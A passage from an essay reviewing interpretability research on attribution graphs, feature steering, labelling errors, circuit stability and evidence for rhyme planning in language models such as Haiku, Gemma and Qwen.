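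In the three examples that Ameisen and colleagues plot, few pairs of features have a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect. If the edges were mostly artefacts of the transcoder, such mismatches would be common.

The correlation is weaker evidence for chains of several steps. Some of the later features lie inside the patched range, where direct effects agree with the graph by design. Separate correlations for direct and indirect effects would show how much this raises the average. The calculation also ignores signs, so if the graph shows one feature exciting another, the pair would count as a match even if the first feature suppressed the second. And because the correlation compares only rankings, a value of 0.72 is compatible with the poor predictions of effect size several layers away in the whole-model comparison.

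### Steering beyond normal activity

Setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues write that they often have to multiply a feature's activity by a negative number to change a prediction meaningfully, and that they often switch on absent features at well above their typical activity. In the rhyming experiments, the factors reach −15. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven".

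One of the clearest examples is an experiment that made Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms. Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese with the help of antonym features in its middle layers. Lindsey and colleagues found synonym features at a similar depth when an English prompt asked for a synonym of "small". In each language, they then inhibited the antonym features and switched on the synonym features. Haiku gave a suitable synonym in the language of the prompt, and the "say large" features became less active.

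Replacing size features on the word "small" with heat-related features from an English prompt about "hot" made Haiku give the opposite of "hot" in English, French and Chinese. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer. Features found on English prompts thus had the expected effects in French and Chinese, which is a harder test than repeating an intervention on the prompt that suggested it.

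The synonym swap set the synonym features to six times their activity on the original synonym prompt, a strength that Lindsey and colleagues describe as unnatural. The answer changed in all three languages at about four times the original activity. This consistency suggests that the same mechanism operates in each language, but it is only weak evidence of what the synonym features do at normal strength.

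Ameisen and colleagues suspect that strong steering is necessary because their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. A group may leave out other features with the same role, and constrained patching can't change what a feature writes after the intervention layer. Suppose the model's full "Texas" signal is 3 units and the "Texas" group supplies 1 of them. Removing the group leaves 2 units. Multiplying the group's 1 unit by −2 would cancel the other 2, which has the same effect as removing the whole signal.

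A less favourable explanation of the same result could be that the group supplied the entire signal, but the signal normally contributed little to the answer. A factor of −2 might still change the answer by pushing the signal to a value it never takes on ordinary text. Researchers could try to distinguish the two explanations by plotting the effect at every strength from 0 upwards. They could also repeat the experiment with a transcoder that captures more of the signal, which should reduce the steering needed if the groups are merely incomplete.

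If steering a whole group of features changes the answer, that doesn't show that every feature in the group contributed. In the acronym example, steering "say _A" by a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output, but a factor of −5 had a clear one. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to "say _A" containing only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and affecting the output only indirectly. Their explanation is plausible, but choosing a separate strength for each group makes the interventions hard to compare.

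Researchers also usually try intervening over several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They have good reason to search, because some ranges block the effect they want to measure. But if three ranges lowered a probability by 5, 12 and 40 percentage points, readers would see only the 40. Control features should get the same search, as the random features did in Birardi and Paulo's swaps. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graphs make much finer predictions than these experiments can test.

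### Experiments with controls

Comparing the features an attribution graph identifies with random ones shows whether the graph's features are more important than those picked by chance. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) reports this comparison for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, using prompts about factual knowledge, code and literature. Removing the features and paths that the graphs identified changed the output probability substantially more than removing random features or edges.

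This test is fairly easy to pass, because most of a model's features should matter little on any one prompt. Eidt and Feldhus's transcoder beat the random baseline with only 512 features per layer and 1,500 training steps, so even a crude transcoder can do it. They measured the size of the change in probability, which can be large even if the graph is wrong about how the features are connected.

*DifFRACT* includes a more demanding comparison, between features chosen from a graph and features chosen by simpler methods. It concerns FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX often paints it red. In the graph for a "red" feature, text features associated with stop signs promote red, while features for the requested colour oppose it. The researchers suppressed the "red" feature together with three others and varied only how they chose those three.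 Each method produced 240 images, from 8 prompts with 30 random starting points each. One annotator judged the images without knowing the method:

| How the researchers chose the three other features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, only the "red" feature suppressed | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
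| Most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph-based choice produced the right colour more often than co-activation, 82.1% against 76.7%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage is that it destroyed fewer objects, though a vision-language model that judged the same images found a smaller gap. It destroyed the object in 33 images (13.8%), and 30 of these came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where it destroyed the strawberry every time. On two other image models, the graph-based choice beat co-activation on both measures, with an AI model as the only judge.

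A graph can also lead to features that a search by activity would miss. From a single graph for "a baseball bat on a table", the researchers took five features that were active on the words "baseball bat" and five "context" features that were influential in the graph but not active on those words. They suppressed each set, unchanged, on 16 prompts with three starting points each. Suppressing the context features kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5% of images, for example by turning the bat into a plain wooden stick. Suppressing the "baseball bat" features did so in only 27.1%, and more often replaced or removed the object.

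*DifFRACT* also tests a case where the graph implies no visible change. One feature, active on the word "dog", appears to suppress cat features. Reversing it with a factor of −60 on dog prompts produced no cats in 36 images, as expected, because other features still supplied the dog. Even a very strong intervention, then, does not produce arbitrary changes. Suppressing the dog features at −60 produced one cat in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features at −20 while reversing the suppressor at −30 turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images. This suggests that the suppressor matters, but the researchers point out that the conditions also differ in strength. A control with only the dog features at −20 would have separated the two explanations.

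These results come from an image model, and the colour experiment used a factor of −80, so they can't establish what happens in Haiku at normal activity. But the colour and context experiments use stronger controls than the original case studies, because they compare features chosen using the graph with features chosen in other ways.

### Which claims the interventions support

The experiments support these claims:

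- The features labelled "Texas" affect Haiku's answer on the Dallas prompt, and replacing them with features for another place changes the answer to match.
- Some features found on English prompts have the same role in French and Chinese prompts.
- A feature's influence in a graph is a useful guide to which other features will change when researchers remove it.
- In an image model, a graph can reveal important features that a search by activity would miss.

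They do not support these claims without further tests:

- Haiku gets most of its answer from the two-step path. This would require separate measurements of that path and the shortcut, without negative steering factors.
- Every feature in a group has the role that the label suggests. Researchers would have to change the features one at a time.
- A graph contains all the important paths. Changing one path can show that it matters, but not that there are no others.
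- A graph predicts how large an effect will be. Researchers would have to write down the predicted size before each intervention, including the strength and the layer.
- Only a graph could have identified the features. This would require comparisons with simpler methods, like the one with co-activation in *DifFRACT*.

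## The choices a researcher makes between graph and story

A researcher makes a series of choices to get from a prompt to a published explanation, and the last of these are steering strengths and layer ranges. Statisticians call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. Even when each choice is reasonable, a researcher who chose differently at several points could arrive at a different explanation of the same model's behavior on the same prompt.

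### From prompt to diagram

In the two Anthropic papers, the choices come in roughly this order:

| Choice | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Picked cases that interested them |
| Target token | Traced back from one token of the answer at a time |
| Transcoder size | Trained CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million features for Haiku, and used the largest for the case studies |
| Pruning threshold | Kept the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence, a threshold that Ameisen and colleagues call "arbitrary" |
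| Feature labels | Wrote brief labels, which Lindsey and colleagues call "very rough interpretations" |
| Grouping | Merged features by hand, which Ameisen and colleagues call "inherently somewhat subjective" |
| Omissions | Left necessary but "boring" nodes out of the diagrams |
| Steering factor | Chose it case by case, in a "somewhat ad-hoc" way |
| Layers | Tried several ranges and usually reported the one with the largest effect |

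The choice of target token determines what the graph can explain. In the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, Lindsey and colleagues first traced back from "rabbit" to see how Haiku produced the rhyme. They then traced a second graph from "like", earlier in the same line, and found that the "rabbit" features promoted phrases of comparison. A team that stopped after the first graph would have had no evidence that the rhyme word also influences the words before it.

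Pruning changes how much there is to explain. For the acronym prompt whose default graph has 55 nodes, the strictest threshold that Ameisen and colleagues tried leaves only 27 and lowers the completeness score to 0.58. Pruning can also change how many features English, French and Chinese appear to share when Haiku gives the opposite of "small". The multilingual groups in that case study contain 27 features. Lindsey and colleagues report that 20 of them are active on all three prompts, but only 10 remain after pruning in all three graphs. The shared portion is 74% or 37%, depending on whether a feature has to be active or influential to count as shared.

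Grouping leaves the most room for judgment because the criterion varies. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes features that promote similar tokens, and sometimes features with similar connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. One group in the Michael Jordan graph combines features for "Michael", for the full name, for other celebrities, and for both Jordan and unrelated things. One feature in the group is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Grouping it with the others is defensible because a feature with several meanings can still contribute to this answer through one of them. But if researchers choose groups to fit a claim, the finished diagram will tend to match that claim.

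The researchers do limit how they group features, generally wanting those in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They did not measure how coherent the groups are, and left readers to judge that from the published interactive graphs.

### Sixty analyses of one prompt

Suppose a researcher could use any of five pruning thresholds, four layer ranges and three steering strengths. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible analyses of one prompt. If a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing each of them, and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is

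1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average it would pass three times, and a researcher who published only a successful analysis could make it look well supported. This doesn't require dishonesty, since someone who tries a few settings and stops after seeing the expected effect has run the same search.

Real analyses are not independent, though. The nodes that survive a strict threshold also survive a looser one, and intervening on overlapping layer ranges changes the model in nearly the same way. If the 60 analyses are equivalent to 10 independent ones, the chance of at least one pass falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they all pass or fail together, it is 5%, the same as for a single analysis.

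Large, specific effects reduce the worry further, especially when the settings stay the same across several tests. In the Dallas experiments, each of five replacements for "Texas" produced the matching capital. Suppose an intervention that merely scrambled Haiku's answer had a 1 in 50 chance of producing the matching capital. A researcher who tried 60 independent settings for each swap would find all five matches about 17% of the time. If one setting had to work for all five swaps, the chance of success would be at most 60 × (1/50)⁵, or about 1 in 5 million.

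Lindsey and colleagues kept the factor on "Texas" at −2 throughout and used only two strengths for the replacements, so their experiment is much closer to the second case, provided they didn't choose the layers separately for each swap. A modest change in the probability of one word, reported for the best of several layer ranges, deserves much more suspicion.

### Checking labels on 10,000 sums

Researchers usually label a feature from a sample of the texts on which it is active, and they can't check the label on every possible text. Addition is an exception because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all of them and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for the approximate size of the sum makes a diagonal band, and one that depends on final digits makes a regular pattern of dots or stripes.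 For these problems, the plot shows exactly when the feature is active.

The plots exposed many mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. The researchers had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it in the texts. The feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Those sums end in 5, but so do 62+73 and 17+28. The mistaken label covers 1,000 of the 10,000 sums, while the correct one covers 200.

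The difference matters because the mistaken label hides a step. A feature that reads the two numbers directly gets one contribution from each, so its total input f, before the threshold, satisfies

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active on 1+4 and on 2+3, the left side is more than twice the threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed the threshold. The feature would then also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore cannot take its input directly from the numbers. It needs intermediate features for particular combinations, like the one for 6 and 9, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features.

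They also found it hard to tell apart features that represent the rough size of a sum at different levels of precision. Other features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, and the researchers couldn't easily tell whether the features were really that selective or those inputs were just common in the texts. They ask how much worse labeling errors must be with "dozens of gradations of refusal features" if labels go wrong in arithmetic. They suspect that labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" cover features with several distinct roles.

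Once corrected, a label can pass demanding tests. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 active in texts that don't look like sums, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the publication year Haiku predicts. When they replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998, as the labels imply. This is only one citation, but it looks very different from the simple sums that had defined the label.

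### The answers 98 and 91

Interventions on 36+59 show how easily people can infer too much from a correct result. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for numbers ending in 6, the later features for the final digit weakened, while those for the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact. Reversing the features for the rough size of either number had the opposite effect. Both results match the two paths in the graph.

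A doubling rule fits only one of Haiku's two answers. In the first experiment Haiku confidently answered 98, which is consistent with the model adding the 9 to itself in the absence of the 6, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same rule, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn readers to take "such numerology" with a grain of salt. Even if each intervention had left a random final digit, at least one of the two answers would fit the doubling rule 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). A reader who accepted other rules too would find a match more often.

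The broad finding that the model adds using parallel heuristics does not depend on a particular transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already described a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic from a study of neurons. The details are less certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from periodic patterns in how models represent numbers and arrived at separate calculations for different remainders. The CLT features only partly match that account, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

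### Twelve prompts and no common feature

A label can also be accurate for one prompt and misleading as a general description. To test whether Haiku has a feature for saying "during", Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that it completes with that word. They found no feature that was active on all twelve, only features that were active on some of them, perhaps because each represents a different kind of context in which "during" comes next.

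In feature splitting, a transcoder divides one concept among several narrower features. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A feature for American cities might then exclude New York and Los Angeles.

The "during" features became less general as the transcoder grew. Transcoder size therefore affects which concepts an explanation can use, as well as the reconstruction error. A smaller transcoder might have a broader "during" feature but would miss more of the computation. Researchers usually keep the larger one and recover the broad concept by grouping narrower features. But the groups they make for two prompts may contain different features, even if both are labeled "say during". The same box in two diagrams is then weak evidence that the model used the same mechanism for both prompts. A better test would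 fix the group's features first, then count the new prompts on which the group is active and affects the answer.

### What would count against a story

An explanation is testable only if some result would count against it. The account of 36+59 meets this standard because it would be wrong if the feature for 6 and 9 were active on sums with other final digits, or if reversing the final-digit features disrupted the rough size of the sum but not its final digit. The Dallas account would be in doubt if inserting "California" produced capitals at random, or if the "Texas" features were inactive in most other texts about Texas.

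However, researchers can explain away many failed tests. If suppressing a group does not change the answer, the group may be incomplete, and the researcher can steer harder. If an expected feature is missing from a graph, the transcoder may have failed to learn it. Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations for finding planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined: gaps in the transcoder, and poems in which Haiku does not plan. Either could be right, but until someone can distinguish them, a poem without such features is not evidence against planning.

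Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning in Qwen-3 models avoids this by setting two conditions, which Birardi and Paulo call falsifiability conditions. A planning feature has to predict the word before the model writes it, and changing the feature has to affect whether the model writes the word.

Birardi and Paulo compared labelled features with random ones in four kinds of two-step question. In three of the four, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but almost never produced the intended new answer. Losing the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a feature's label is correct.

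Lindsey and colleagues' main safeguard was to fix the labels and groups before any intervention, but this did not cover the steering factors or the layers. There was also no preregistration or blinding, so the people who labelled a feature could know the prompt, the answer and the explanation being developed.

Blinding the labels would take fairly little work. One person could label the graph's features, mixed with features from unrelated graphs, using text examples and without seeing the prompt. A second person could use only those labels to predict what each intervention will do. If the predictions failed, the team would know that the story had depended on information not in the labels.

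### Automated labels and groups

Written rules take some of the judgment out of labelling, because anyone who applies them to the same data gets the same result. In probe prompting, the method of Birardi and Paulo, a language model writes a few short prompts about the concepts in the original one. A program then records where each feature is active and sorts the features into four roles:

- features that detect one particular word;
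- features that detect a family of related words;
- features that are active diffusely and seem to represent a relation or context;
- features that promote a word that is about to come.

One feature in Gemma's Dallas graph was active on "is" in the original prompt, so a person might have labelled it a detector for that word. On the new prompts it was active on several function words, by far most strongly on "the" right before "capital", so the program labelled it "say capital".

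The rules also depend on researchers' choices. For example, a feature counts as a detector for one word if the same token is its strongest on at least 80% of the probe prompts. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the rules' thresholds on pilot graphs and froze them before the main run of 44,596 interventions. They did not test how much the results would change if the thresholds were 10% or 20% higher or lower.

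They also compared their groups with human ones on the Dallas graph. The program put 458 of its 1,182 features into eight groups, whereas the published human version has 21 features in five groups. They tried to redirect the answers for the other 49 states to "Austin". The automated groups succeeded in 40 cases, the human groups in 38, and random features in none. Features chosen only for their influence in the graph succeeded in at most 6. The labels clearly contain useful information about what the features do. But two very different groupings did about equally well, so this test doesn't show which describes the model better.

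The same experiments measured how much the choice of features to steer affects the results. Steering only the features for the intermediate step and the answer raised the success rate by 14 to 33 percentage points compared with also steering those for the original clue. Both options are reasonable defaults, so two teams could have chosen differently and reported quite different results.

ADAG, the system that Arora and colleagues used to cluster neurons in Llama, groups units by what they do on a set of prompts. For each neuron it calculates how much every earlier token contributed to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It compares two neurons on both lists, sets negative similarities to zero, and combines the results with a harmonic mean:

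similarity = 2xy / (x + y)

Here x is the similarity of their inputs and y the similarity of their outputs. If two neurons both respond to "Dallas" (x = 0.9) but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it (y = 0), their combined similarity is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.45. This keeps neurons with opposite effects out of the same group. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for the capitals and 20 for a study of harmful medical advice.

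ADAG then has a language model write labels and scores each label by how well another model can use it to predict the neurons' inputs or outputs, with 1 meaning perfect correlation. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, the automated labels averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's labels averaged 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison somewhat favours the automated system, because its score is for the best of 20 attempts and the judge is also a language model.

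A label that predicts a profile well can still mislead about what an intervention will do. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that made Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous advice about taking pills, and steered several groups of neurons. They generated 50 answers for each setting:

| Label of the group | Harmful advice after removing the group | Harmful advice after doubling its activity |
|---|---|---|
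| No intervention | 28% | 28% |
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |

The results for the "pills safety redirect" group matched its label. But removing the "medication safety deflection" group eliminated the harmful advice, and removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled it. An auditor who relied on those two labels to make the model safer would have removed the wrong group.

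### Statistical tests and unstable circuits

Methods for testing circuits statistically come mostly from research on an older type of circuit, made up of attention heads and whole MLP layers. Faithfulness scores for these circuits are very sensitive to experimental details, so some studies try to measure the uncertainty.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn three informal expectations about circuits into tests. A circuit should do the task as well as the full model. Without the circuit, the rest of the model should retain no information about the task. The circuit should also contain no unnecessary edges. For the last test, they add random paths to the circuit, assume these are useless, and check whether removing an original edge matters more than removing an added one.

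Because this means testing many edges, they use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. For the 60 analyses described earlier, each would have to pass at 0.05 / 60, or about 0.083%, to keep the overall risk of a false positive below 5%. The correction is stricter than necessary when results are correlated, but using it requires a researcher to count the attempts.

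Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. The two built into a model by hand behaved as expected. None of the four found in trained models passed all three tests, although one passed two, and all were far better than random subnetworks. Two circuits approximated the model about as well after 20% of their edges were removed. A pass only means that the test found no clear violation, which is more likely with little data. The researchers therefore added tests in which the circuit has to beat random circuits, so that having little data makes a pass less likely.

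Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much a circuit changes when the data or the settings do. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, searched for a circuit in each, and compared every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Rewording the prompts gave an average of 0.80.

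The choice of search settings could matter far more than the data. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a sentence about an event with any year later than the event's starting year. Two variants of the search produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared just 3 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of the examples, so someone who had run only one variant could not have told from this score that the other circuit existed.

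Some of this instability comes from the approximations that reduce the computation needed for the search. But when Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges exactly in GPT-2, the effects still varied considerably between examples, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. They recommend that researchers report how stable a circuit is and how it depends on their settings. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

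These figures do not apply directly to attribution graphs. The circuits in the study summarise many prompts, while an attribution graph describes one, so there is no dataset to resample. The problem returns when someone generalises from one graph to how the model answers a type of question. To test such a claim, researchers could trace reworded versions of the Dallas question with several transcoders and pruning thresholds, and report how often a path through "Texas" appears. Features from different transcoders do not match one to one, so researchers would have to compare labelled groups of features and set the rules for labelling and grouping in advance.

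## Planning, deciding and other mental words

Even if every path in a graph survived tests like these, researchers would still have to choose words for what the circuit does. Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku plans its rhymes, engages in motivated reasoning, and may have a simple form of metacognition, or knowledge about its own knowledge. These words imply more than the experiments measure. People can usually drop a plan when it stops working, and they tend to act on a motive in other situations too.

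### The couplet about the carrot

The prompt is a request for a rhyming couplet, followed by the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. Haiku's most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues contrast improvisation, in which a model selects a rhyme only at the end of the line, with planning, in which it selects a possible last word first and then writes a line that leads to it.

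In the graph for "rabbit", features on the word "it" activate features for its rhyme sound, and these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break. The "rabbit" features then promote a "say 'rabbit'" group just before the last word. Several experiments tested this account:

- Suppressing the planned words or the rhyme sound at the line break, or injecting others, strongly changed the probabilities for the last word.
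- The researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token after another. Only the intervention at the line break changed the last word.
- Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line, as the graph for "like" implied, and Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

In a test on 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The words before "green" lead up to it well, but the line no longer rhymes. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the idea of the animal as well as the word.

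### Criteria for planning

Researchers use "planning" for anything from a faint trace of a later word to a deliberate choice between options. Five criteria, from weak to strong, cover most of this range:

| Criterion | Requirement | Evidence in Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Early trace | Activity at an earlier position carries information about a later word | Yes, in about half of the poems |
| Forward effect | That activity causes the model to write the word | Yes, in the couplet and in most injections |
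| Backward effect | It also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits | Yes in the couplet; only sample lines for other poems |
| Alternatives | Several possible endings are active at once, and shifting the balance changes the line | Yes, in the couplet |
| Comparison | The model evaluates the alternatives against a goal, and the result decides between them | Not shown |

Lindsey and colleagues claim something close to the last criterion when they write that Haiku is "considering multiple alternatives" and that models use representations of goals to "select for goal-maximizing behavior". But two features can be active without the model considering alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rhyme sound adds 2.0 to both "rabbit" and "habit", and the mention of a carrot adds 1.0 to "rabbit" alone. "Rabbit" wins 3.0 to 2.0, although no step in the circuit compares the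 two.

A defender could reply that the totals measure how well each word fits the rhyme and the sense, and that this is all that evaluating options involves. In that case, a candidate that fails the goal should usually not be chosen. Yet "green" ended the line even though it does not rhyme with "light". This is evidence that the model does not check the rhyme, but it is not decisive, because strong steering could override such a check. A better experiment would inject rhyming and non-rhyming words at normal strength and see whether the rhyming words are chosen more often.

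*Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying how language models represent possible futures, lists three reasons why an internal state might reveal several valid options. The state may encode general relations in the environment, the model may have worked out the consequences of each option, or the researcher's decoder may have learned to reconstruct them. Only working out consequences resembles deliberation. "Rabbit" and "habit" could both be active just because they rhyme with "grab it". Traces of unused options seem to be common. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, 2026) reports that models keep information about correct continuations they do not use, and that how far ahead they plan depends on the task.

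### Two conditions tested on Qwen-3

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation of a word must cause the model to write that word at some position after the next one (a forward effect), and it must also cause the model to write a context in which the word fits (a backward effect).

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may have an "Austin" feature active at "Texas", and removing it may prevent the later "Austin". That meets only the first condition unless the feature also helps produce "is", which is unlikely because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital. They also argue that an early trace of a later token is not enough to show planning. If a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, researchers can probably predict its future tokens from its internal state, but counting by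 twos requires no planning.

Qwen-3 models were tested on choosing between "a" and "an" before a word they had not yet written, such as "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Removing features for the planned word made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models favour by default.

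Hanna and Ameisen consider two rival explanations. First, an "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, but the effects became much weaker when they froze the other features so that only direct effects remained. Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. They answer that the models also choose between "is" and "are" before a number they have not yet written, where this explanation is less plausible. Results for the Spanish articles "el" and "la" were weaker. The evidence supports a backward effect that spans only a single word.

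In couplets, however, Hanna and Ameisen found that steering a model toward a new rhyme changed the middle of the line without preparing for the new ending. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. To test whether the earlier words helped lead to the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each case.

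This test may miss small backward effects. The model was still being steered when it completed the lines, so it had the new rhyme available whichever line it read. But the circuits also look more like improvisation than like the Haiku graph. Near the end of the second line, features that represent the approaching end of a line direct attention back to the first line, where the model gets the rhyme sound. A few circuits contain more specific features, such as one that promotes "night" before the model writes "in the night".

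### The line break in other models

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) separates early information about a rhyme word from its effect on later output. Ma and Rui first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the coming rhyme word from a model's internal state. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes predicted the word much better from the state at the line break than from the state at the first word of the new line. This could happen without planning, since the state at the line break may just carry information from the rhyme word that ends the previous line.

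They then replaced the state at one position with the state from a poem with a different rhyme, a technique called activation patching. The table gives the share of new lines that switched to the other poem's rhyme when they patched all layers:

| Model | Patch at the last word of line 1 | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
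| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Each figure comes from 100 lines based on five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is large. A patch at the last word can work even if the model improvises, because an improvising model still uses that word when it produces a rhyme. An effect at the line break is harder to explain by improvisation. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break reproduced about 90% of the effect of the best single-layer patch.

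Haiku's behaviour at the line break is therefore credible, since a different method revealed similar behaviour in an open model. But it is unusual among the models tested. Size alone does not explain it, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

Jacopin divides Anthropic's result into three claims: steering works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there. In open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, only the first claim held, and the effective position was right before the rhyme. Random features also had their strongest effects there, so steering may work at only one position because interventions in general have the most effect there, not because the model selects the word there. This objection is weaker for Haiku, whose effective position is several words before the rhyme.

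When Gemma 2 2B had to write a whole line, injecting a word at the line break made that word the first in 703 of 720 lines but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin had chosen the injected features for the words they promote, so they might have been the wrong kind. He therefore replaced the entire state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation, which fits Ma and Rui's finding of no effect in their smaller Gemma models.

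Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for planning in *What's the plan?*, which tests 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model, they computed the average difference between its states on lines with two different rhymes, then added that difference at one position. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

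Maar and colleagues also measured the backward effect. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish the line. The model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favoured that rhyme. This is good evidence that models prepare for a rhyme, but the preparation may start late. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect in four couplets, and they usually mattered only towards the end of the line.

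Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", but their results for Qwen3-32B agree with Ma and Rui's finding that interventions work at the rhyme word and not at the line break. Maar and colleagues count this as planning because the rhyme word's representation influences the rest of the line. Ma and Rui say the model has no causally active planning site at the line break. The two teams disagree more about what "planning" means than about what the model does.

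### The same prompt in Gemma, and other tasks

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the "grab it" prompt, and the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that promote a later word. Suppressing such a feature also had to change the next word, change at least one word between that and the later word, and remove the later word from the text. No feature met all the conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last position, so the researchers' working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised the rhyme.

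On programming problems, the same model sometimes met these criteria for planning and sometimes improvised, even within one answer. In one program that sorts pairs by their second element, a feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that leads to the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

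These conditions are easier to meet than they look. Changing one word of a program often changes the rest, so a later "1" can disappear for many reasons. In another example, Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for the "2" in a formula to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the task description. Suppressing this feature made the model write a different kind of program. The feature may encode a plan, or it may only affect how the model reads the task. Running the same test on random features would show how often it gives a false positive.

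A failure to find planning in other domains is also hard to interpret. Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), reports that the transcoders for small models contain distinct groups of features for rhyme sounds but nothing comparable for types of code or cooking terms. Small models might plan in those domains in ways this method cannot detect.

Anthropic has since studied the couplet with another method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a system that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions show that the larger model Opus 4.6 "plans to end its rhyme" with "rabbit" ahead of time. Such a description is evidence of an early trace, but to establish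 a forward or backward effect, researchers also have to change the activity and see what the model writes.

### "Motivated reasoning" with a cosine

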